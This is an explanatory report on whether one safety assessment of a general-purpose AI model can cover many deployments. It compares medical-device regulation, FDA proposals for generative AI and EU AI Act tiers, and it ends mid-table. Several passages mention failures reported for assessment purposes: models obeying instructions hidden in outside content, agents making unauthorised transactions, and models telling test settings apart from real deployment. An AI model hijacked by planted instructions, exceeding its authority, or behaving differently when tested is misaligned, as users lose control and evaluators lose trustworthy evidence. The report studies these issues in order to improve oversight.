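# Grouping Uses of a General-Purpose AI Model So That One Safety Assessment Covers Many of Them

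## What it means for one safety assessment to cover many uses

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies build the same model into many products. One model may write software for a bank, tutor a schoolchild and search case law for a solicitor. Its developer tests it before release, but nobody can run a full safety assessment for each of the thousands of uses that follow. Regulators, governments and AI companies have therefore looked for ways to group uses so that one assessment can justify many deployments. They group uses differently, and they disagree about how far evidence from one setting holds in another.

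Suppose a hospital buys access to a general-purpose model and uses it in four ways. The model drafts discharge summaries, which tell a patient's next doctor what happened during the stay, and a physician checks each one before signing it. It answers patients' messages about their symptoms. It ranks applicants for jobs at the hospital. It also books appointments as an agent, meaning it uses software tools (here the hospital's calendar and email) instead of only producing text.

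This hospital is invented, but its mix of uses is ordinary. In July 2026 Sheba Medical Center in Israel signed a deal to use OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare across its clinical, research and operational teams (Pennic, *Sheba Medical Center Partners with OpenAI*, 2026). *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that put an assistant inside its patient record system. Twenty-eight physicians in nine specialties tried it for a month. After good feedback, the hospital opened the assistant to everyone, and over five months 1,028 users started 14,910 conversations. This is a small case of the problem, since the hospital used experience in some departments as grounds for use in all the others.

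Could one assessment cover all four of the invented hospital's uses? The ways they fail have little in common.

| Use | A serious failure | Who might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting discharge summaries | The draft leaves out a drug allergy | The physician who signs |
| Answering patients' messages | The reply tells someone with signs of a heart attack to wait until Monday | Perhaps nobody |
| Ranking job applicants | Equally qualified people from one group come out lower | A recruiter, but only by comparing many rankings |
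| Booking appointments | The agent cancels the wrong patient's operation | Scheduling staff, after the fact |

A count of omissions in discharge summaries is not evidence of whether the model treats job applicants fairly. Other evidence applies to all four uses. For example, if the model readily obeys instructions hidden in a document, an outsider could manipulate it through a patient's message, an applicant's CV or an incoming email. A single assessment can settle some claims for the whole hospital, but others must be settled separately for each use. The hospital needs to settle both kinds before it can call any one of the four uses safe enough.

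### Models, systems and deployment contexts

Much of the difficulty starts with the difference between a model and a system. The model is the trained network, and the system is the finished product around it, including its instructions, tools, data sources, interface and safeguards. The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, makes a similar distinction. Callaghan Innovation's *EU AI Policy Fact Sheet 5 General purpose AI*, a New Zealand government summary of the law, describes a general-purpose system as a model together with components such as hardware, software and a user interface. According to the European Commission, an agent usually counts as a system too because it has an interface.

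One model can sit inside systems that behave quite differently. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable, which anyone can use, and Mythos, for which organisations must apply, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Even a short set of instructions can change the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, includes a test of agents in simulated workplaces with email, browsing and sales software, designed to give them many chances to go wrong. OpenAI ran each model with and without a policy that lists when the agent must stop and ask the user for approval. With the policy, the rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. These rates depend on the instructions as well as the model, so the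 rates measured with the policy don't apply to a booking agent built without it.

Systems also change after purchase. In September 2026, OpenAI announced tools that let healthcare organisations connect ChatGPT to authorised patient records (Broderick, *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records*, 2026). Such a connection adds a data source and new ways for the system to fail, even if the model stays the same.

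A deployment context is one actual setting in which a system is used, defined by the system, its task, its users, the people it affects and the checks around it. The invented hospital has one model and at least four deployment contexts. It may have many more, because discharge summaries on a children's ward and on a cardiology ward involve different patients, drugs and physicians.

A safety assessment is the set of tests and arguments used to argue that a model or system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power have long written such arguments as safety cases, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes as structured justifications that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, specifies that a requirement for evidence should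 state the claim, the test method, the acceptance criterion, the population, the workload, the version and the treatment of uncertainty. For a model that drafts discharge summaries, the claim might be that fewer than one signed summary in a thousand omits a drug allergy. The population might be adults leaving medical wards, and the workload might be the number of drafts a physician has to check in a shift. Stating these details makes the limits of the assessment clear. If the patients are children instead, or the physician has to check twice as many drafts per shift, the claim may fail even though the model is the same.

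A use category is a group of deployment contexts for which a scheme requires the same assessment. Categories ranked from less to more demanding are called tiers. An assessment made in one context transfers to another, untested context if its verdict is also true there. A licence is legal or internal permission to deploy in one context based on an assessment made in another. Granting or refusing a licence is a decision, and it does not determine whether the assessment in fact transfers. A hospital committee, for example, may license a use to which the assessment does not transfer, or forbid one to which it does.

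*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "situation-generalization" for the assumption that a model's behaviour generalises across the real-world situations that matter. Most assessments of AI systems rely on this assumption. The paper argues that, for systems with behaviour as complex as that of current agents, the assumption needs extensive evidence from a large variety of situations, and that gathering this evidence is a hard empirical task.

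### What a typical assessment tests, and what it leaves to the hospital

Much of a system card concerns dangerous capabilities, meaning what the model could do on its own or for someone who wanted to cause great harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Developers also test whether the model refuses harmful requests. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI assembled difficult conversations that resemble real ones and counted how often the model's responses stayed within OpenAI's safety policies. Tests of honesty can be very simple. In one, OpenAI gave the model a task that would normally require a web search, disabled the search tool, and counted how often the final answer failed to mention that the tool was unavailable.

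A safety assessment can also measure how reliable a model is on particular kinds of task. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 out of 100, adjusted for answer length, on HealthBench Professional, a set of test cases drawn from clinicians' work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports similar tests, including healthcare benchmarks, and adds a question-answering test for social bias.

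The hospital can use much of this. Whoever sets up the booking agent will want to know how well the model resists instructions planted in outside content. Gray Swan, a security company, tried to hijack GPT-6 Astra this way and, with fifteen attempts at each scenario, had an estimated success rate of 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI ran most of its own tests without the safeguards of its finished products, to expose the model's underlying behaviour, and concentrated on hard cases, so the error rates are not estimates for ordinary traffic. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) criticises safety evaluations more generally, because most examine isolated prompts and responses without the interface, the user or the purpose. OpenAI also cautions that a model with no failures in its tests of obedience to restrictions may still break restrictions in other settings.

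The deployer is responsible for whatever the shared assessment leaves out. According to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the EU AI Act defines a deployer as a body that uses an AI system under its own authority, and a provider as one that develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name. Anthropic's Usage Policy sets requirements for high-risk uses that the customer must meet. Anthropic and OpenAI don't know how a hospital words its job advertisements or how tired its physicians are when they sign documents.

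*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) illustrates the missing evidence for one task. The study used GPT-4 to summarise 100 random adult visits to a San Francisco emergency department, then checked each section of the summaries for errors. Ten per cent of the summaries contained inaccuracies, 42% contained invented information and 47% left out something clinically relevant. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these rates are no guide to current models, but the method is still useful because a reviewing physician can use it to see where errors are most likely. Inventions were most common in the section on the plan for the patient, and omissions were most common in the physical examination and the history of the complaint, detail that a score on a general health benchmark does not provide.

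### Categories that are too broad or too narrow

A category that is too broad allows uses that the evidence does not cover. Suppose the hospital treats everything the model writes about patients as one category, tests only the discharge summaries, and then uses the result to approve automated replies to patients. Suppose also, for illustration, that the model makes a serious error in one text out of a hundred in both uses. Physicians catch nine out of ten errors before they sign the summaries, so one summary in a thousand goes out with a serious error. Nobody checks the replies before they are sent, so one reply in a hundred does, which is ten times the rate. The assessment does not transfer to the replies, even though the model's own error rate is the same, because the summaries were safe partly due to the physicians' review.

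Modifying the model can have the same effect. A hospital that fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on its own notes may keep treating it as the model the vendor tested. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes countering this mistake with a standard notice that safety properties "do not automatically transfer" to derivative models and that anyone who fine-tunes a model must supply new evaluations.

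Categories that are too narrow lead to unnecessary repeat testing. If twenty wards use the same summary tool in the same way, and each reviews a hundred of its own summaries, the hospital pays for two thousand reviews when a few hundred might have been enough. This error attracts less blame because narrow categories look cautious, but it can reduce safety as well as waste money. A ward that reviews only its own hundred summaries has about a 10% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a thousand, while a team that reviews all two thousand together has about an 86% chance. Pooling provides this benefit only if the wards are alike in whatever causes the failure, and somebody has to check that they are.

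*AI-GRACE* avoids both errors. When an agent gains new actions or more authority, the framework calls for an evaluation that corresponds to the change, but not for a universal set of tests. If the booking agent were allowed to cancel appointments as well as make them, the framework would call for tests of cancelling.

### Setting scrutiny and reusing evidence

A category can be used to decide how much scrutiny a use needs or to justify reusing evidence from one use in another. These purposes are separate, but discussions of "risk categories" tend to conflate them. Fire inspectors may hold a hospital and a school to the same strict standard, since many people in either building would struggle to get out, but they would not certify the school based on an inspection of the hospital.

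Uses need similar stakes to share a level of scrutiny, but they need similar causes of failure and similar checks to share evidence, for which the stakes matter much less. Wrong advice about chest pain and an unfair rejection from a job can both do lasting harm, so the hospital could reasonably demand thorough testing of each, but the tests would have little in common. Summarising old letters for an archive is much less risky than summarising a patient's stay for discharge, but much of what testers learn about omissions in one would apply to the other. The hospital would set a stricter pass mark for the discharge summaries.

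A scheme for grouping uses can be very good at determining how much scrutiny each use needs without giving any grounds for reusing one use's assessment for another. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* observes that regulators and developers increasingly treat numerical thresholds, such as the amount of computing a model uses or its capability score, as stand-ins for acceptable safety, and that these thresholds are often incomplete or dependent on context. Such a threshold can help a regulator pick out the models that deserve a close look, but it gives a hospital no reason to think that a safety result for a model used on the wards also holds when the model is used in the personnel office.

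### Five positions

Medical device regulators, above all the US Food and Drug Administration, classify a product by its intended use, as declared by its maker, and examine the finished product. The EU AI Act sorts systems mainly by field of use and places its heaviest duties on those in listed high-risk fields. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, ranks a service by the worst consequence of a security failure and lets one federal agency reuse an assessment made for another. The AI companies sort by what a model can do and who is asking, so a vetted laboratory gets help the public does not. The remaining position is that safety is a property of the deployment, and that every deployment needs its own assessment. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) describes the contrast behind this position, between an "upstream" tradition that tests and evaluates models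 and a "downstream" one that assesses risk in the context of use.

These positions differ on what to sort and what to test. A device regulator wants evidence about the finished product, while an AI company does much of its testing on the model. The choice of what to test largely determines who does the testing, because a developer can test a model for everyone who uses it, but only a hospital can test how the model works in its own wards. The positions also differ on whether passing an assessment in one place should count in another at all. FedRAMP was designed to allow this, while advocates of separate assessment reject it.

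Whether one assessment can cover a category of uses depends on how much the true failure rate differs between contexts within it, which no legal definition can settle. Separate assessments are mostly waste if the rate hardly differs, but wide differences make a licence little better than a guess. These differences are hard to measure. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) raises the possibility that safe behaviour is partly a response to the format of the test, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reported that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment. When models do this, an assessment may not transfer even to the use the testers had in mind.

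## Classifying by intended use and testing the finished product: medical devices

Medical device regulators first classify a product by its intended use, because how much harm an error can do depends on the use. A general-purpose model might suggest a recipe to one person and tell another how much insulin to inject, and a wrong quantity is far more dangerous in the second case.

Regulators also want evidence about the finished product, because what a company adds to a model can make its answers better or worse. The law firm WSGR, writing about the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thinks test results for a model alone are unlikely to show that a device built on it is competent.

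In the US, a general-purpose model is usually not itself a medical device. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), an FDA briefing for the agency's outside advisers, explains that developers generally do not intend general-purpose models, which the FDA calls foundation models, for use as medical devices. The same foundation model could be used in both a product that identifies tumour tissue in biopsy images and a chatbot that discusses the results.

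The weakness of this approach is that intended use can be hard to define. A maker can state precisely what a thermometer is for, but a chatbot built to explain test results may also suggest a treatment if the patient asks. The FDA acknowledges in the briefing that a device may be hard to classify if the limits of its intended use are unclear.

### Classes, routes to market and exemptions

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. Makers of devices in every class must follow general controls, which include registering with the FDA, reporting injuries and malfunctions, and managing quality. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, carry low risk and usually face few other requirements. Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, carry moderate risk and may also be subject to special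 controls, which are requirements for one type of device, such as a performance test. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, carry high risk and generally need premarket approval, for which the maker must supply clinical evidence about its own device.

Most AI devices are in Class II and reach the market through a 510(k) notification, in which the maker must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the maker must have data showing that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

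A maker with a low- or moderate-risk device and no suitable predicate can make a De Novo request. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type, and later makers can cite the device as a predicate. Innolitics, a consultancy that guides companies through FDA review, counted 86 AI devices that the agency authorised in the second quarter of 2026, 84 through 510(k)s and two through De Novo requests (*Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, 2026).

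Under the 21st Century Cures Act, the FDA does not regulate software for hospital administration, patient records, or encouraging a healthy lifestyle without reference to disease. The Act also excludes some clinical decision support, meaning software that gives recommendations to health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for its advice. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify for this exemption. The FDA updated its guidance on wellness products and decision support in 2026. The Congressional Research Service calls the changes somewhat deregulatory, while Innolitics' *2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates* describes them mostly as tighter definitions and extra examples.

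Under these exemptions, whether FDA reviews a product depends heavily on how its maker describes it. An app that offers comfort may avoid review, while a similar app that claims to treat depression cannot, even if the same model writes the replies in both. According to FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), companies sell most mental health apps as wellness products, without FDA review. By then, the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, but none for mental health. General-purpose chatbots also answer medical questions, though their makers don't market them as medical devices.

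### Grading software by the patient's condition and the software's role

In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a matrix for grading medical software by how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output matters to the medical decision. Category IV is the highest grade.

| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
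|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software that diagnoses a stroke from a brain scan falls in Category IV, because the patient could die and the doctor acts directly on the output. Software that only gives background information to a doctor treating a mild rash falls in Category I.

Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, follows similar reasoning. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa by default. It is in Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors the body's processes is in Class IIa, or Class IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software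 is in Class I.

In June 2025 an EU advisory group of national regulators revised its guidance on classifying software, without changing Rule 11 itself. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the regulation, including a rewritten Rule 11 that would put some software in lower classes. The proposal cannot take effect until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree to it.

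The law firm Cooley (2023) noted that the FDA no longer used the international matrix as the basis for its guidance on decision support. Both the matrix and Rule 11 determine only how much scrutiny a product needs, not whether evidence about one product can count for another.

### Reusing evidence through equivalence

The 510(k) route does let a maker rely partly on the record of somebody else's product. This makes sense if the products share whatever causes failures. If a new thermometer contains the same sensor as an old one, years of accurate readings from the old one are good evidence about the new one. The shared part is harder to find in AI software. Two programs that look for the same disease in the same kind of scan may have been trained on different patients and may miss different cases.

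Small differences can also add up. Suppose a first device detects 95% of strokes, and reviewers accept any successor whose detection rate is at most two percentage points below its predicate's. If each new device uses the previous one as its predicate, the fifth successor could detect only 85%, even though each one passed its comparison. Reviewers would see the full loss only if they compared the fifth successor with the first device.

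*FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) traced such chains and found that more than a third of the AI devices examined had a predicate that did not use AI. This is legal if the technological differences do not raise new kinds of safety question. But a predicate without a trained model provides no evidence of how a trained model behaves with unfamiliar patients, so the maker has to supply that evidence itself.

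In *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (2024), Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 authorised AI devices, or 43%. Researchers had tested only 22 of the 521 in randomised trials.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) compared a list of 950 authorised AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices had 182 recalls between them, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that some of the faults could have been found beforehand.

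Defenders of the 510(k) have reasonable replies. Makers send the FDA confidential test data, so a missing publication does not mean nobody tested the device. In the recall study, 890 of the 950 devices had no recall, and a recall may be a software correction that shows monitoring is working. Requiring a trial for every modest improvement would also keep better devices from patients. The two studies show that the public often cannot check the evidence behind an authorised device, but neither compared devices that closely resembled their predicates with devices that did not, so they don't show that borrowed evidence caused the failures.

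### UpDoc and planned changes

UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin, shows what equivalence can and cannot carry over. Sources also disagree about whether the FDA has authorised any device based on generative AI (AI that produces new content such as text or images), and UpDoc is central to that question. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the agency apparently had not. Two months later, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cited UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as proof that a device using a large language model can get 510(k) clearance.

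FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc describes something more limited and never mentions a language model or generative AI. The FDA classified the product as a drug-dose calculator. A doctor or other professional sets the treatment plan, the patient reports blood sugar readings and symptoms, and the software calculates the next dose from the professional's rules. The predicate was d-Nav, an earlier insulin calculator with the same intended use.

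The company does say that it uses language models. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) cites 2024 news coverage that named GPT-4 among them, and a June 2026 company announcement about language models that talk to patients. But Innolitics could not determine whether the announcement was about the version cleared in December or a later one. In September 2026, nine months after the clearance, a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI.

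The FDA appears to have cleared a device whose conversational interface may contain a language model, but not to have authorised any device as a generative AI device as of September 2026. Part of the disagreement may come from definitions. In its 2024 briefing, the FDA reserved the term for devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality. UpDoc may fall outside that definition because fixed rules calculate its doses.

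Equivalence works quite well for the dose calculation, since UpDoc and d-Nav use similar inputs to do the same job, but less well for the conversation. Patients type their readings into d-Nav on a keypad, while with UpDoc they can also speak or chat. The summary attached to the clearance letter from the FDA (2025) lists this as a key difference. If a patient says "one hundred and fifteen" and the software records 150, even a sound formula will start from the wrong number. The company tested its software, its cybersecurity and how well patients and professionals could use the product, but ran no clinical tests. The FDA's decision summary gives no error rate for spoken readings.

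The clearance also covers some future versions of UpDoc. The company submitted a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes a maker plans and the tests each must pass. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and a maker that stays within its plan needs no new 510(k). UpDoc's plan covers changes such as new insulin products, more ways to enter data and translations of the interface. Every change must pass all the planned software tests and leave the fixed dosing rules unchanged.

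Such a plan is a licence with limits, and its tests serve as bridging tests, which are small tests of whether an earlier assessment still holds after a change. It suits changes that a maker can describe in advance, such as adding Spanish to a menu. If patients could also report their readings in spoken Spanish, the company would need to test how often the software misheard them, because tests of the menu would not measure this.

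### The FDA's proposal for generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments. The agency states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations for evidence. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Formal guidance may be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the agency's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices led to an action plan in 2021 and to the main guidance only years later.

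The FDA suggests grading each function of a device on two axes. The activity axis has four levels, which are giving information without directing anyone, directing someone's action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone. The consequence axis runs from limited to severe harm if someone relies on a wrong output. In the examples Innolitics reproduces, advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low and advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, though both functions only give information. A device that prescribes antibiotics on its own for a confirmed throat infection ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

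An output's place on the activity axis does not depend only on its wording. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an instruction any less directive. The FDA would also consider how a conversation develops, because a chat that begins with general information can end in personal instructions. A function for patients may rank higher than the same function for doctors, since patients are less able to spot a mistake. This approach would partly solve the problem of unclear intended use, because reviewers would look at what the device is likely to do as well as what its maker says it is for. However, the grid does not correspond to Classes I to III, and the FDA has not said how much evidence each part would require.

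The FDA would test "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed", according to text quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Testing the foundation model alone would not be enough. But a device that accepts any question can receive too many inputs to test a representative sample, the traditional method. The agency therefore bases its approach on medical training, in which examiners test a doctor's main skills and supervisors then watch the doctor at work.

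Benchmarking, the equivalent of the exam, means running the device through large sets of standard tests without involving patients. The FDA lists ten elements, and a maker would use those that fit the device's intended use and risk.

| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Does the device send people for urgent care when they need it, and only then? |
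| Safety | Staying within scope | Can users or hidden instructions push it beyond its purpose? Does it refuse too much? |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | Does it sound confident when the evidence is disputed or out of date? |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Does it follow current guidelines and notice drug interactions? |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Does it ask the right follow-up questions before reaching a conclusion? |
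| Clinical proficiency | Measurement and calculation | Does it adjust doses for weight and kidney function, and notice implausible values? |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Can patients understand it, and does it encourage them to trust it too much? |
| Generalisability | Robustness | Do answers stay consistent when users rephrase a question or talk for a long time? |
| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Does it work for people with different dialects, accents and reading levels? |
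| Agentic tasks | Planning and using tools | Does it notice tool errors and stop for a human before an irreversible action? |

Exams work for doctors partly because examiners have long experience of which skills go together in people. A doctor who can explain drug interactions can nearly always read a dosing chart. Nobody has comparable experience with AI devices, so a device's good score on a test may be weaker evidence of skills the test didn't cover. Another problem is that the questions in public test sets may have been in the model's training data. The FDA asks whether independent organisations could keep test sets that developers cannot see. The judge of the answers, whether a person or a language model, would have to be independent of both the device's maker and the model's developer.

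Since benchmarks may not predict how a device performs in a clinic, the FDA adds clinical confirmation, which could take five forms. In a retrospective evaluation, the maker runs the device on inputs from past patients. In a shadow deployment, the device runs alongside current care, but staff do not see its outputs. Trained actors can play standardised patients, as they do in medical exams. Clinicians can judge the device's output on real cases. The most demanding form is a prospective study, in which researchers follow new patients and may assign them at random to care with or without the device. The FDA would not require a prospective study for every device.

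These forms measure different things. A shadow deployment at the hospital in the earlier example could show how often draft replies to patients contain errors, but not whether patients would follow bad advice. WSGR notes that the FDA may assess the human and the AI as a team when a professional checks the output. The result would then depend on the people as well as the product.

The most contested idea is to let makers do less testing before release if they monitor the device more closely afterward. The FDA is considering whether to accept the "greater premarket uncertainty" about benefits and risks that would result. To monitor the device, the maker could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after changes, ask independent clinicians to review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance.

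Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers, strongly favours the trade. It argues that a study before release tests one model version on one group of patients, whereas monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more doubtful that the FDA will make the trade. The agency's earlier guidance allowed a similar trade for other devices, but in her firm's experience officials have been reluctant to make it.

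Monitoring directly addresses the problem of transfer because it collects evidence where people use the device. But patients bear the risk while that evidence accumulates, which may take a long time. A clinician who reviews 200 conversations a month has about a 2% chance each month of seeing an error that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. The TEMPO pilot programme already lets some companies collect data from real use without prior authorisation. According to MedTech Dive, one participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent.

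### One file about a model, cited by many device makers

If every maker has to test its own finished device, many will investigate the same foundation model, often without access to the information they need. To address this, the FDA has suggested a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. The model's developer would send confidential information directly to the agency, and device makers could refer to it in their applications with the developer's permission. A lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive compares this to the way a manufacturer of gel capsules can show the FDA its recipe without revealing it to the drug companies that use the capsules.

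The file could describe the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its results for different patient groups, and the developer's promises to give notice of updates. Reviewers could then work from one account when they examine twenty devices built on the same model. But Hall Render stresses that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Each maker would still have to prove that its own device is safe and effective.

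A master file would share evidence without granting permission to sell anything, whereas a 510(k) allows a new product to be sold because of its equivalence to an earlier one. The shared file would include results on the model's resistance to hidden instructions, which matter for every use, but the maker of a symptom checker would have to supply its own results on whether the product sends people with chest pain to hospital.

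One practical weakness of the arrangement is that developers have limited incentive to disclose anything, as the FDA recognises. Another is that their models change, so a file about last year's version may no longer describe the model in the device. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering a range of controls for changes, from a note in the maker's quality records to authorisation before the change takes effect. The agency also asks how makers should detect updates they did not initiate. Makers could use the original benchmark results as a baseline.

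Patients, healthcare providers and device companies filed hundreds of comments on the paper (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Provider groups want technology companies to be held accountable for the safety and performance of these devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools.

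Makers know their products best, but they don't control the places where people use them. One authorisation can put the same device into hundreds of hospitals, so even a scheme that tests the finished product depends on results from the test sites holding at all the others. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well but don't always do so, and that academic medical centres scrutinise AI tools heavily themselves. A small clinic without the staff for such checks has to rely much more on the authorisation.

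## Classifying by field of use: the EU AI Act

The legislators behind the EU AI Act made most of their judgements in advance, whereas medical device regulators judge products one at a time, after the maker has said what each is for. The legislators listed fields, such as hiring, education and policing, in which a wrong decision can deny someone a job, a university place or their freedom. They then attached duties to AI systems intended for particular uses in those fields.

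The best argument for this approach is that companies can know their duties before they build anything. A start-up that plans to sell CV-sorting software can find recruitment on the list and budget for the extra work. It does not have to wait for a regulator to measure how often the software goes wrong, and the classification is the same in every member state.

A list drawn up in advance also helps where victims rarely find out what happened to them. A rejected job applicant sees only the rejection, whereas someone whose insulin pump fails will usually notice. The European Commission argues similarly in *AI Act*, its overview of the law, that Europe needs the rules because people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, and so may struggle to tell whether it treated them unfairly.

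The list suits software built for one job. A general-purpose assistant can sort CVs, mark essays and summarise evidence for a judge, so it might fall under several entries on the list or none. The Commission did not publish a draft answer to this problem until May 2026.

### Four tiers, and two routes into the high-risk tier

The top tier consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases. In 2026, legislators added the ninth, a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

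High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and cybersecurity. Before selling a system, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against these requirements. Providers of most systems in the listed fields do this assessment themselves, and only some biometric systems, which recognise or classify people by their bodies or behaviour, need an outside assessor.

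The third tier carries transparency duties, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. Piñeiro (2026) writes in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that these duties should help people recognise when they are dealing with AI. The Commission adopted final guidelines on them in July, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). All other systems fall into the bottom tier and face almost no duties. The tiers can overlap. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk and must also make clear that it is a machine.

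The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. The first applies to products covered by the laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. Many AI devices covered by the EU's medical device regulation are high-risk for this reason.

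The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed this route. A component used only for convenience, efficiency or better performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that stops a lift's doors from closing on someone would count, but software that sends the lift to the busiest floor normally would not. The amendment also moved machinery to a separate track under machinery law. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) date from May, before the amendment, so the final version will have to take account of these changes.

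The second route is Annex III, which lists eight fields and the high-risk uses within each.

| Field | Example of a listed use |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces with a database |
| Critical infrastructure | Acting as a safety component in the supply of water, gas or electricity |
| Education | Deciding who gets a university place |
| Employment | Selecting job applicants |
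| Essential services | Assessing a person's creditworthiness |
| Law enforcement | Judging how reliable a piece of evidence is |
| Migration and border control | Helping officials examine asylum applications |
| Justice and democracy | Helping a judge to interpret and apply the law |

A system can operate in one of these fields without being high-risk, because only the listed uses count. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give many examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not. A border gate that compares a traveller's face only with their passport photo is not high-risk, but a gate that also compares it with a criminal database is. This distinction reflects a difference in how often the system will fail. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons. The passport check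 makes one comparison per traveller, while a search through 10,000 faces makes 10,000 comparisons, which gives about a 10% chance of at least one false match.

Other boundaries in the Act depend less on how a system might fail. An accounting firm that is legally required to check for money laundering, and uses AI to do so, does not have a high-risk law enforcement system. If the police delegated the same detection work to the firm, the system could fall under the law enforcement heading. The software might wrongly flag the same customers in both cases. Stricter rules make sense when the state is involved, since a false alarm could lead more directly to an arrest. But most of the test evidence would be the same for both uses.

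### Exemptions for minor tasks

Some software in the fields listed in Annex III does little more than clerical work. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that would otherwise be high-risk if the system meets at least one of four conditions. The examples below follow the Commission's draft.

| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the year group applied for | Labelling documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" |
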